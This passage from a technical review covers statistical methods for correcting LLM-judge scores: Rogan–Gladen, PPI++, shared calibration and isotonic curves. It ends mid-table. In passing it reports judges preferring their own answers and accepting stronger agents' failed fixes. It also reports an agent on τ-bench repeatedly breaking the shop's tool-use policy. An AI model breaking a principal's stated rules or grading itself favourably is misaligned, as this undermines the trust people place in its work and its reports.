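The Rogan–Gladen estimate uses human labels only to measure the judge's errors. It ignores something else they show, which is how many of the labelled answers were correct. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. It starts from the human labels and adjusts for how the labelled answers differ from the rest, as measured by the judge:

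estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

In the original PPI the weight λ is always 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance.

Suppose people mark 64% of 200 randomly chosen answers correct. The judge accepts 68% of those answers and 70% of all the others. The labelled sample was apparently slightly harder than the rest, so 64% is probably a little low. PPI adds the full 2-point difference between the judge's two acceptance rates, for an estimate of 66%. PPI++ adds only part of that difference, because the judge's verdicts are only partly reliable. For the judge in the earlier example, the best weight on the difference is about 0.63, which gives 65.3%.

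A useless judge would get a weight of zero, leaving just the human average. With enough data to choose the weight well, PPI++ is therefore never less precise than the human labels alone. For the same judge and a true accuracy of 66.7%, the four methods compare as follows, again with unlimited test answers:

| Method | Margin with 200 labels | Labels needed for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.2 points | 13,500 |
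| Human labels alone | 6.5 points | 8,500 |
| PPI | 5.6 points | 6,400 |
| PPI++ | 5.1 points | 5,300 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this order of the three corrections holds generally. When the labelled answers are a random sample and the judge is better than chance but imperfect, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. For correct/incorrect labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be. For graded or continuous scores, a more flexible correction can be more precise.

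The difference in width between Rogan–Gladen and PPI intervals is largest for weak judges, because only Rogan–Gladen divides by J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is small for those judges. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6.

They also tried the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen. A 96-point interval covers almost every possible win rate.

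Each PPI++ comparison had only 41 to 49 labels. By the usual formula, those labels alone would give an interval roughly 25 points wide, so the judges apparently added nothing, even with PPI++. They predicted these votes poorly, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. The true win rates were 52%, 50% and 45%, too close for any method to separate reliably with so few labels.

### Labels from a different set of answers

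PPI's advantage depends on the labelled answers being typical of the answers it is applied to. Lee and colleagues argue that they often aren't, because developers reuse the same labelled calibration set for new answers. If the share of correct answers differs between the two sets, PPI is biased but Rogan–Gladen isn't.

Suppose the same judge scores a model whose true accuracy is 50%, so it accepts 60% of the model's answers, but 75% of the answers in the calibration set are correct. The judge happens to accept 75% of the calibration set too, so PPI makes no correction and gives 60%. PPI++ is further off, at about 66%, because it relies more on the unrepresentative human average. Rogan–Gladen gives exactly 50% because it uses only the judge's error rates, which haven't changed.

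Chen and colleagues don't dispute this. Their proofs assume a random sample, and they leave shifts between the two sets to future work. The papers recommend different methods because they make different assumptions about where the labels come from. PPI uses the share of correct answers in the calibration set, which makes its estimates more precise if that share is representative but inaccurate if it isn't.

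Rogan–Gladen has its own weakness because it requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets. Singh and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes seem to be harder to spot, and a judge that misses more of them has lower specificity. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that answer length and style could also change the error rates, and suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows error rates to vary between groups, and fits them together with the model's score. However, splitting the labels between groups leaves fewer for each, and the margin of error was already wide.

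A developer who can get new human labels should collect them for a random sample of the answers being scored, drawn separately for each model. PPI++ is then unbiased by design, even if the judge's errors differ between models. Rogan–Gladen is the better choice when only an old calibration set is available and there is good reason to think the judge makes the same mistakes on the new answers.

### How many labels a judge can save

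Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any of these methods can achieve. They assume that the labelled answers are a random sample, that people and the judge both give yes/no verdicts, and that the method is unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are. The judge then multiplies the effective number of labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the running example ρ² is 0.38, so the multiplier is 1.6 and 200 labels do the work of about 320. More judge calls can't raise this ceiling.

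The paper's main result is that ρ² can't exceed one half when a judge's agreement with the human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score. Such a judge can at most double the effective number of human labels.

The limit is less surprising if we compare such a judge with one that accepts every answer. If a model is right 90% of the time, the judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time but provides no information. The judge in the example would agree with people 88% of the time on that model, so its verdicts can't be very informative, and its multiplier would be only 1.3.

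The limit is higher for better judges. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could multiply the effective number of human labels by up to four. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found multipliers above two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 predicted experts' preferences, the multiplier approached two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts raised the multiplier, but it stayed below two for models about as good as the judge.

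These experiments are from 2024. Judges have improved greatly since then, but so have the models they judge, and the theorem depends on how the two compare, so progress in AI doesn't make it obsolete. Its limit may not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, for example when the judge has a reference solution, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. Choosing which answers to label, instead of sampling them uniformly, might help too, although Dorner and colleagues found that sampling by group rarely gave more than a twofold gain for leading models. The proof also covers only one model's score at a time. It applies to a head-to-head win rate, but not to the difference between two models' marks on the same question, which can be −1, 0 or 1 instead of a yes/no verdict.

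*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapted PPI++ at Amazon to measure the share of relevant products among the top search results. On a public dataset with 30 labelled queries, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's scores for 3,000 queries reduced the standard error from 4.45 points to 3.67, which is equivalent to having about one and a half times as many labels.

They then compared a live search system with two new versions, using 100 labelled queries and 8,400 that only the judge had scored. The table shows the estimated gain in the share of relevant products among the top four, under a strict definition of relevance.

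| Method | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | +2.0 points | +2.3 points |
| Human labels alone | +4.6 points | +2.5 points |
| PPI++ | +5.0 points | +4.1 points |

The judge's scores alone put version 2 slightly ahead, while PPI++ put version 1 ahead. In a trial with real customers, daily sales rose 4.1% under version 1 and 1.7% under version 2. But the 100 human labels alone also put version 1 ahead, by a wider margin than PPI++ did. When only the top result counted, PPI++ put version 2 ahead by 0.2 points. The trial therefore supports having human labels more than it supports combining them with a judge's scores.

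### Corrected scores above 100%

Correction can give a model an accuracy above 100%, which is impossible. If a judge's sensitivity is 0.9, this happens with any raw score above 90%. A small excess may be sampling error, but a large one suggests that the error rates don't apply to those answers or that someone entered the wrong number in the formula.

One failed use of the correction seems to have resulted from a wrong number. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven judges could pick the better of two answers when one contained a planted error. They measured each judge's overall accuracy and its accuracy on four types of error, then applied Lee and colleagues' correction to all 35 figures. Thirty of the corrected figures were above 100%. GPT-4o mini's overall accuracy went from 71% to 114%, and its accuracy at spotting omissions from 95% to 174%.

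Li and colleagues attribute the figures above 100% to the four groups of questions being easier than the full set from which they estimated the error rates. That may have made some of the figures worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because five of the seven overall figures, which come from the full set, were also above 100%.

The formula uses the share of answers a judge accepts to estimate how often the evaluated model is right. Li and colleagues instead entered the share of verdicts the judge got right. They had the true labels, so this figure already measured the judge's accuracy and needed no correction.

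Working through the algebra shows why the results cluster around and above 100%. Their two error rates were apparently the judge's accuracy with the better answer in first place and in second place. If the judge is equally accurate in both positions, sensitivity, specificity and the raw score are all the same number, say 0.8, and the formula gives

(0.8 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 1

The result is 100% for any judge better than chance. If the judge favours one position, its two error rates differ and the result moves above or below 100%. On an easier group of questions, the raw accuracy is higher but the error rates stay the same, so the result is even higher.

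Li and colleagues noticed that the values were impossible and kept the uncorrected accuracies as their main results. The standard code for the correction caps every estimate at 100%, so it would have reported all 30 impossible values as perfect scores.

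## When the correction points the wrong way

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may want to label only one model's answers, estimate the judge's error rates from them, and use those rates to correct every model's score. Lee and colleagues showed that the Rogan–Gladen estimate allows this if the judge's error rates are the same for every model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined what happens when the rates differ between models.

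In one comparison, a model that was really 4.8 points ahead came out 12.7 points behind on the judge's raw scores and 33 points behind after the correction. Correcting a wrong order requires giving each model its own calibration set, because a shared correction can't reverse it. In that comparison, however, the results from separate calibration sets either were too uncertain to use or exaggerated the lead.

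### One calibration set stretches every gap

Let p be the share of a model's answers that the judge accepts. If models A and B share one estimate of specificity and one of Youden's J, the gap between their corrected scores is

(p_A + specificity − 1)/J − (p_B + specificity − 1)/J = (p_A − p_B)/J

Specificity cancels, so the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. As long as J is positive, the corrected scores keep the raw order. If the judge has put the wrong model ahead, the correction then makes that model's lead look bigger.

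It doesn't make the lead look much less certain, either. Fiedler's approximation for the variance is

variance of corrected gap = variance of raw gap / J² + raw gap² × variance of J / J⁴

The first term is the ordinary sampling error, scaled by the same factor as the gap. Only the second term, which comes from uncertainty about J, makes the result less significant than the raw one.

Prediction-powered inference does not avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that when PPI++ uses one model's labels to correct another model's score, only a weight of 1/J removes the bias, and with that weight the formula becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

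### Two models with a known answer key

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, whose answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler gave the judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, each model's reasoning without its final answer letter and asked whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer.

Calibration used a random third of the questions in each subject, and testing used the rest. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma a new model with no labels yet. The table gives Gemma's score minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

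| Subject | Judge | True gap | Raw gap | J on Qwen's answers | Gap after shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | 0.516 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | 0.671 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | 0.382 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | 0.528 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |

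Each corrected gap is almost exactly the raw gap divided by J. In biology with Mistral Large, the wrong lead was 5.3 standard errors from zero before the correction and still 4.3 after.

The size of the corrected gap also depends on whose labels the developer has. On Gemma's biology answers, Mistral's J was only 0.094. Dividing the raw gap by that would put Gemma 135 points behind, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

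### Where the biology reversal came from

Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It also accepted most of the wrong answers, 60.5% of Qwen's and 65.2% of Gemma's. J is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones. It was 0.38 for Qwen but 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones.

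The difference in sensitivity caused nearly all of the distortion in the judge's scores, although Fiedler's discussion emphasizes the low specificity on Gemma's answers. The models' true accuracies were 76.6% for Gemma and 71.8% for Qwen. With the error rates above, these accuracies imply judge scores of about 72% for Gemma and 88% for Qwen. If the judge had accepted Gemma's correct answers as readily as Qwen's, Gemma would have scored about 91% and led. Equalizing only the specificities would have left Gemma at about 71%.

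Favouritism towards a judge's own family doesn't explain this, because the Gemma 4 judge also rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers. The task may be part of the reason. The key marks the final letter and the judge marks the reasoning, so the judge rejects a correct answer if its explanation is thin. Both judges would mark Gemma down if its explanations were less full in biology, but Fiedler doesn't test this.

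In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li works out how large a difference in error rates must be to reverse two models. Using B's value of J, the expected raw gap is

raw gap = J × true gap + differential error

where

differential error = accuracy of A × difference in sensitivity − (1 − accuracy of A) × difference in specificity

Both differences are A's rate minus B's. The order flips when the differential error has the opposite sign to the true gap and is larger in size than J times that gap. In biology, J times the true gap was 0.38 × 4.8, or 1.8 points, and the differential error was about −17 points. If two models are 2 points apart and J is 0.6, an opposing error of just over 1.2 points is enough to flip the order.

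The shared correction divides everything by J. This restores the true gap to full size but also enlarges the differential error, here by a factor of 2.6.

### A false lead in mathematics, a lucky one in law

Gemma and Qwen were practically tied in mathematics, at 73.8% and 73.5%. The shared correction still gave Qwen a statistically significant lead under both judges. With Mistral Large, it put Gemma's accuracy about 7 points too low. By Fiedler's bias formula, 5.4 of those points come from the difference between the judge's error rates on the two models, and the rest come from noise in the calibration labels.

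In law, Mistral Large scored both models 39 points too high, but that shared offset cancelled, leaving a raw gap of +2.5 points, close to the true gap of +2.6. The close match was a coincidence, because J was below 0.2 for both models, which should have shrunk the gap to less than half a point. Some bias towards Gemma must have made up the difference. The shared correction then raised the estimate to +12.6 points, with an interval from −7.1 to +37.4.

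### Separate labels for each model

Fiedler also corrected each model's score using labels for that model's own answers. The Rogan–Gladen version used twice as many labels as the shared correction. The table gives two results for PPI++, one with the same number of labels as the shared correction, split between the models, and one with twice as many.

| Subject | Judge | True gap | Rogan–Gladen, double labels | PPI++, same labels | PPI++, double labels |
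|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

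In mathematics, both methods correctly found no clear difference, and PPI++ did so without any extra labels. In biology, the Rogan–Gladen intervals are so wide that they are almost uninformative, because Gemma's correction divides by a J close to zero.

PPI++ put the right model ahead in biology but estimated its lead at about three times its true size, and three of its four intervals exclude the true gap. A poor judge shouldn't bias PPI++ if the labelled answers are a random sample. Fiedler's formula gives a best weight of about 0.08 for Mistral's verdicts about Gemma, so the estimate for Gemma depends almost entirely on the share of its labelled answers that were correct. Fiedler nevertheless takes the biology result as a warning to doubt every method when the judge is this poor.

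The more likely cause is the choice of calibration questions, which may have suited Gemma better than the test questions did. Both judges relied on those questions, and both overshot by a similar amount. All the biology results come from a single random split, so repeating it with other splits would show whether this was bad luck.

### What the simulations add

Fiedler's simulations set the judge's error rates exactly. Model B is always 5 points more accurate than model A, and the judge's sensitivity equals its specificity for each model. One set of simulations varies J for both models but keeps it 0.05 higher for B. The other fixes J at 0.3 for A and raises it for B.

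A difference of just 0.05 in J made the shared correction's 95% intervals miss the true gap too often, including at moderate values of J. The bias was much worse at low values. In the second set, the shared correction had become less accurate than the raw scores by the time the difference in J reached 0.3.

Suppose A is 70% accurate and B is 75%, and J is 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B. The judge then scores them 56% and 65%, so the raw gap is 9 points, while the true gap is 5. Dividing the raw gap by B's J widens it to 15 points, and dividing it by A's J widens it to 30.

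Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided most of this bias but were very imprecise at low J. PPI++ intervals contained the true gap close to 95% of the time throughout. These conditions suit PPI++ because the simulated calibration and test answers come from the same population.

### Comparing J across models

Fiedler proposes trusting a corrected comparison only if J is reasonably high for each model and the difference in J between the models is small, with an interval that includes zero. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends using J to choose judges, because J doesn't depend on how many of the answers are correct.

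The second check clearly flagged the failure in biology but missed others. In each row below, the shared correction produced a 95% interval that excluded the true gap. The figures are Gemma's rate minus Qwen's.

| Subject and judge | Difference in J | Difference in sensitivity | Difference in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | −0.05 (−0.20 to +0.10) |
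| Mathematics, Mistral Large | −0.12 (−0.25 to +0.02) | −0.06 (−0.10 to −0.02) | −0.06 (−0.19 to +0.07) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | −0.03 (−0.14 to +0.08) | −0.04 (−0.09 to +0.01) | +0.01 (−0.09 to +0.11) |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | −0.10 (−0.25 to +0.04) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.16) | −0.16 (−0.25 to −0.07) |

In engineering, the correction turned a true gap of +1.2 points into +20.8 (interval +12.2 to +31.9), although the interval for the difference in J includes zero.

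Part of the problem is sample size. An interval that includes zero may also include differences large enough to reverse the ranking. In mathematics, 430 labelled answers per model gave a margin of error of about 13 points on the difference in J. Reducing that to 2 points would take nearly 20,000 labelled answers per model, enough to rank the models without a judge.

The other problem, which more labels wouldn't solve, is that J adds sensitivity and specificity together. A judge that is more lenient with one model accepts more of that model's correct answers, which raises sensitivity, and more of its wrong answers, which lowers specificity. The two changes can cancel in J even though both raise the model's score.

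Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.8 on A's answers, and 0.9 and 0.7 on B's, so J is 0.6 for both. If A is 70% accurate and B is 65% accurate, the judge accepts 62% of A's answers and 69% of B's. The shared correction divides the 7-point gap by 0.6 and puts A 11.7 points behind, although A is 5 points ahead.

Something similar happened in engineering, where Mistral Large accepted more of Gemma's correct answers and more of its wrong ones. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have raised a warning in both engineering and mathematics with Mistral Large as the judge, but it would have missed the false lead under the Gemma 4 judge. The most direct check is to estimate the differential error, with an interval, and compare it with the gap the developer wants to report.

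A single accuracy figure for the judge is even less useful for checking a comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) applied the same reasoning to studies that compare prompts instead of models. An automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. It had an F1 score of 0.916, where 1 means no missed claims and no false alarms. But on 300 matched cases, its scores showed a 9.3-point difference between two prompts, while a separate rater found a 2.3-point difference.

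For another pair of prompts, Crayton tried separate Rogan–Gladen corrections based on 48 labels each and got an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points. No comparison changed sign. The separate rater was also a language model, so the study shows that the judge and the rater disagree about the size of the difference, but not which is right.

### What to report

Fiedler's checklist asks for the following when a study corrects a judge's scores:

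- the correction method, and whether each model had its own calibration labels
- the number of labels, and which sources of randomness the intervals cover
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals
- the difference in J for every comparison between models, with an interval

If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result. The checklist sets no minimum for J, and the law and mathematics results suggest that no single cutoff would be safe. Reporting the raw gap next to the corrected one would also help readers see how much of a lead comes from dividing by J.

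The checks require much of the labeling that shared calibration is meant to save. Measuring a difference in J takes labels for both models, and a developer who has those can calibrate each model separately. Fiedler suggests that once a judge has proved stable across a set of models, later evaluations can share calibration. That is reasonable for the same models on similar questions, but riskier for a new model.

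### How far the result extends

The proof that a shared correction preserves order holds for any models and any judge with a positive J. But we can't tell from Fiedler's data how often a judge gets the order wrong before correction. The data cover only two small, older models, chosen for their similar accuracy, which makes reversals more likely. The main analysis uses two subjects, and an appendix adds law and engineering. Each answer is labelled either correct or incorrect, so the exact formulas don't apply to scores out of 10, although a judge can be biased towards particular models on any scale.

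Li tested calibration reuse on coding agents, models that fix bugs in real software, with the projects' own tests as the reference. Three judges assessed 20 pairs of older and newer versions. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old one raised the average error in the gap between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and increased the error in 59 of 60 cases. Noise explains some of this, since J was typically between 0.19 and 0.38. But in simulations where the judge treated all agents alike, the correction multiplied the error by only 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

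All three judges were also more likely to accept failed fixes from stronger agents, even on the same task. Correcting a new agent's scores with error rates measured on an older, weaker version will therefore tend to overstate the new agent's performance.

Li also found a confident reversal on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. On the benchmark's retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62%, according to the final state of the shop's database. GPT-6 Sol, as the judge, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1.

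The shop's policy forbids an agent to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this an average of 7.4 times per successful conversation, and GPT-4o did it 0.5 times. In its explanations, the judge, GPT-6 Sol, cited the rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The judge was arguably right about the policy, but the benchmark's score ignores that rule. Error rates measured on GPT-4o would not reflect Claude's habit of breaking it.

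Reversals seem to occur mostly in close comparisons. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested 25 agent configurations on a successor to τ-bench. The main judge preferred the worse agent in 31% of pairs whose success rates were within 10 points of each other, but in under 1% of the other pairs. Reweighting the scores by type of simulated customer improved the ranking on the data used to fit the weights, but not on customer types left out of the fit.

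A more careful way to reuse old labels is to model why the judge errs. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses past human and judge comparisons to learn how each judge responds to features such as an answer's length and formatting, then adjusts the judge's verdicts on a new model that no human has rated. On Chatbot Arena data, this method placed new models more accurately than those it was compared with.

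The method assumes that the measured features capture all of the judge's bias and that the new model's answers are similar enough to past ones for the learned pattern to apply. It would not correct for a habit like Claude's on τ-bench unless that habit was one of the measured features.

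## Ranking with few human labels or none

Few developers have an archive of human votes as large as Chatbot Arena's. Some can afford a few hundred trusted labels, and others have only judge scores.

A few hundred labels can put a cheap judge's scores on a trusted scale, but this corrects the level of the scores much more than their order. Without labels, we can recover the order of the models from a judge's scores only if the judge treats all models alike, and with graded scores even that isn't enough. Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

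### Converting cheap scores to trusted ones

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, collect trusted labels for a small share of the answers and use them to fit a curve that converts a cheap judge's scores to the labels' scale. The curve can have any shape as long as a higher judge score never converts to a lower value.

The fitting method is isotonic regression. Suppose the judge gives four answers scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and their trusted labels are 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. The labels should rise with the judge's scores, but the middle two are out of order. The method replaces both with their average, 0.6. If any drops remained, it would repeat this step until there were none. The fitted curve then converts a 5 to 0.4, a 6 or 7 to 0.6 and an 8 to 0.8. The converted scores of the labelled answers have the same average as their labels. A system's estimated quality is the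 average converted score of all its answers.

Because the curve can bend, it can sometimes correct a wrong order, which a shared Rogan–Gladen correction can't. In the earlier example of uneven compression, model B fell behind because the judge scored answers worth 90 as 75. A curve that converts 75 back to 90 puts B ahead again.

The curve can't remove a judge's preference for a particular model, because two answers with the same judge score get the same converted score no matter which model wrote them. A two-stage version corrects for preferences that follow a measurable feature such as length. It predicts the label from the judge's score and the answer's length, then fits the rising curve to that prediction. A long answer scored 8 can then get a lower converted score than a short answer scored 8.

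### Including the curve's own error

The curve is only an estimate, so a confidence interval has to allow for error in the curve as well as for the choice of questions. One way to measure this error is to split the labelled answers into K groups, refit the curve without each group in turn, and see how much the system's score moves:

curve variance = (K − 1)/K × Σ (score without group k − average of these scores)²

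Intervals that add this variance are still too narrow, partly because they don't correct for bias in the estimate. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a corrected estimate, which resembles prediction-powered inference:

estimate = average converted score + average of (label − converted score) over the labelled answers

In the second term, the conversion for each labelled answer comes from a curve fitted without that answer. The interval comes from repeating the whole procedure on 2,000 random resamples of the prompts.

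They tested this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system that deliberately gave poor, confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, rather than from people. The experiment therefore tests whether a cheap judge can predict an expensive one's scores, and provides little evidence about whether either agrees with humans.

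| Basis of the 95% interval | Share that contained the true score |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0% |
| Converted scores, treating the curve as exact | 15–52% |
| Converted scores plus curve variance | 70–89% |
| Corrected estimate with resampling | 93–99% |

The ranges cover different numbers of prompts and labels, and the figures exclude the deliberately poor system. The raw intervals missed every time because the two judges' scales differ, and the intervals were narrow and built around scores on the wrong scale.

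The effect on the ranking was much smaller:

| Scores used | Typical error in a system's score (out of 100) | Pairs of systems in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 8.3 | 90.9% |
| Converted | 2.2 | 91.8% |
| Converted, allowing for length | 2.6 | 94.4% |

Conversion removed almost three-quarters of the error in the scores but barely changed the ranking, which would make sense if most of the error was an offset shared by all the systems. Adjusting for answer length improved the ranking more, presumably because some systems write longer answers than others.

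With about 5,000 prompts and 250 labels, shared by all five systems, the version that allows for length ranked 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. The 99% overstates the method's accuracy. Five systems make only ten pairs, and four of those include the deliberately poor system. The 50 repetitions at this sample size also used nearly the same prompts, so they differed mainly in which answers had labels. The 94.4% in the table, which also averages over smaller samples, is a better guide.

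Landesberg and Narayan also tried reweighting one system's stored answers to represent another's, instead of generating new answers. The resulting rankings put fewer than half of the pairs in the right order.

### Does the curve transfer to another system?

A curve fitted to one system's answers may be wrong for another's. The proposed check is to label 50 to 200 answers from each new system, subtract each answer's converted score from its label, and test whether the average difference is zero. If it isn't, Landesberg and Narayan advise fitting a new curve for that system or not reporting an absolute score for it.

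The second run of Llama 3.3, the changed prompt and the larger Llama all passed. The deliberately poor system failed because its converted scores were 31 points higher than GPT-5's labels. Landesberg and Narayan say it was still ranked correctly, since its corrected score of about 0.48 was well below the others' scores of around 0.75. These numbers are inconsistent. A corrected score of 0.48 implies an uncorrected score of 0.79, which would have ranked the worst system first and made 99% accuracy impossible. More likely, 0.48 is the score before correction and the true score is about 0.17. If so, the system was ranked correctly despite the 31-point bias only because it was so much worse than the others.

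The test can miss biases that matter in a close ranking. If the differences between labels and converted scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, 200 labels give a margin of error of 2.8 points, so a system with an undeserved advantage of 2 points would usually pass.

It can detect larger cases of self-preference. On a set of programming problems, GPT-4o mini's converted scores for its own answers were 6.5 points too high, a statistically significant difference.

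The method also needs the labelled answers to be representative. On 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, it gave intervals of ±1.5 points, compared with ±13.5 for Rogan–Gladen with the same number of labels. But when the share of wins in the labelled set was 30% or 70% instead of the true 51%, its estimates were off by 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen's were off by less than one.

### Limiting the judge's error rates

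For correct/incorrect verdicts, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes constrained maximum likelihood. The method uses a small set of answers that both people and the judge have marked, and a much larger set from the same model that only the judge has marked. It finds the model's accuracy θ and the judge's sensitivity and specificity that make all these verdicts most likely.

For example, the probability that an answer is correct and the judge accepts it is θ × sensitivity. If only the judge has marked an answer, the probability that the judge accepts it is the judge's expected score from the Rogan–Gladen correction.

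The method adds the logarithms of these probabilities over all the answers and finds the values that maximize the total. With few labels, the result can include implausible error rates, so the method restricts the ranges of sensitivity and specificity.

The developer doesn't have to supply these ranges, because they are calculated from the human labels. Each is a 75% credible interval, which contains the true rate with 75% probability given those labels and a neutral starting assumption. For example, if the judge accepted 90 of 100 correct answers, the range for its sensitivity is about 0.86 to 0.93.

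The ranges come from the same labels as the estimate, so they add no information about the judge. They reduce random error but add some bias, because both true rates fall inside their ranges only about 56% of the time (0.75²). For a model with 95% accuracy, a small error in sensitivity shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in specificity.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. Using separate ranges for answers on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. Those reductions are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 40% more labels. But the tests estimated one model's failure rate at a time. A ranking would need labels for every model, and the small biases might differ between models.

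### What one judge's scores can reveal without labels

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines when judge scores alone determine the true order of the models, assuming an unlimited supply of questions.

The question is easiest to answer when the judge marks each answer correct or incorrect. A model's score, the share of its answers the judge accepts, then lies between the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers and the higher rate at which it accepts correct ones. The more accurate the model, the closer its score is to the higher rate.

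Without labels, we don't know how often the judge accepts wrong answers or how often it accepts correct ones. Suppose it accepts 60% of model A's answers and 70% of model B's. If it accepts 30% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, the models' true accuracies are 50% and 67%. If those rates are 50% and 80%, the accuracies are 33% and 67%. B is ahead in both cases, and would be for any other pair of rates that fits, as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

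This proof requires the two points to be the same for every model, a condition Vossler and colleagues call constancy. A weaker version allows judges to treat their own answers differently if there are at least two judges and four models. Constancy rules out judge-by-model interaction, so it didn't hold in Fiedler's biology comparison, where the judge ranked the wrong model higher.

With three or more score levels, even constancy isn't enough. Suppose that answers are wrong (1), partly correct (2) or correct (3), and that a judge gives two models these scores:

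| | Share of 1s, 2s and 3s | True average if the judge makes no errors | True average if the judge gives a 1 to a quarter of partly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45%, 15%, 40% | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Model B | 25%, 60%, 15% | 1.90 | 2.10 |

Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, and in both the judge treats the two models alike. But A is better under one explanation and B under the other. A judge that is harsh on partly correct answers lowers B's scores more, because B gives more of them. Without labels, adding more questions, however many, can't show which explanation is right.

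With scores of 1, 2 and 3, the earlier line becomes a triangle. The shares of the three scores add up to 100%, so each model can be plotted as a point on a flat surface. The judge's typical mixes of scores for wrong, partly correct and correct answers give three more points, and every model lies inside the triangle they form. Many triangles fit around the same models, and some give different rankings. If the models are far enough apart, nearly all plausible triangles give the same ranking.

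### Putting the doubt into the rank

Vossler and colleagues use Bayesian inference to handle the unknown triangle. They start with a prior, which is how plausible they take each kind of judge to be before looking at the data. They then keep the kinds of judge that fit the scores and rank the models under each. If the remaining probability is split evenly between the first two explanations in the table, A and B each have an even chance of being first. A second setting controls how far the judge may depart from constancy, and loosening it usually widens the range of possible ranks.

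The test covered 19 models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini as judges. GPQA is a set of hard science questions, marked right or wrong. Omni-MATH is a set of competition maths problems, which the judges marked on three levels. Omni-MATH's "true" scores came from an LLM judge that could see a reference solution.

| Method | GPQA: correlation with true ranking | GPQA: 95% intervals that contained the true rank | Omni-MATH: correlation | Omni-MATH: intervals |
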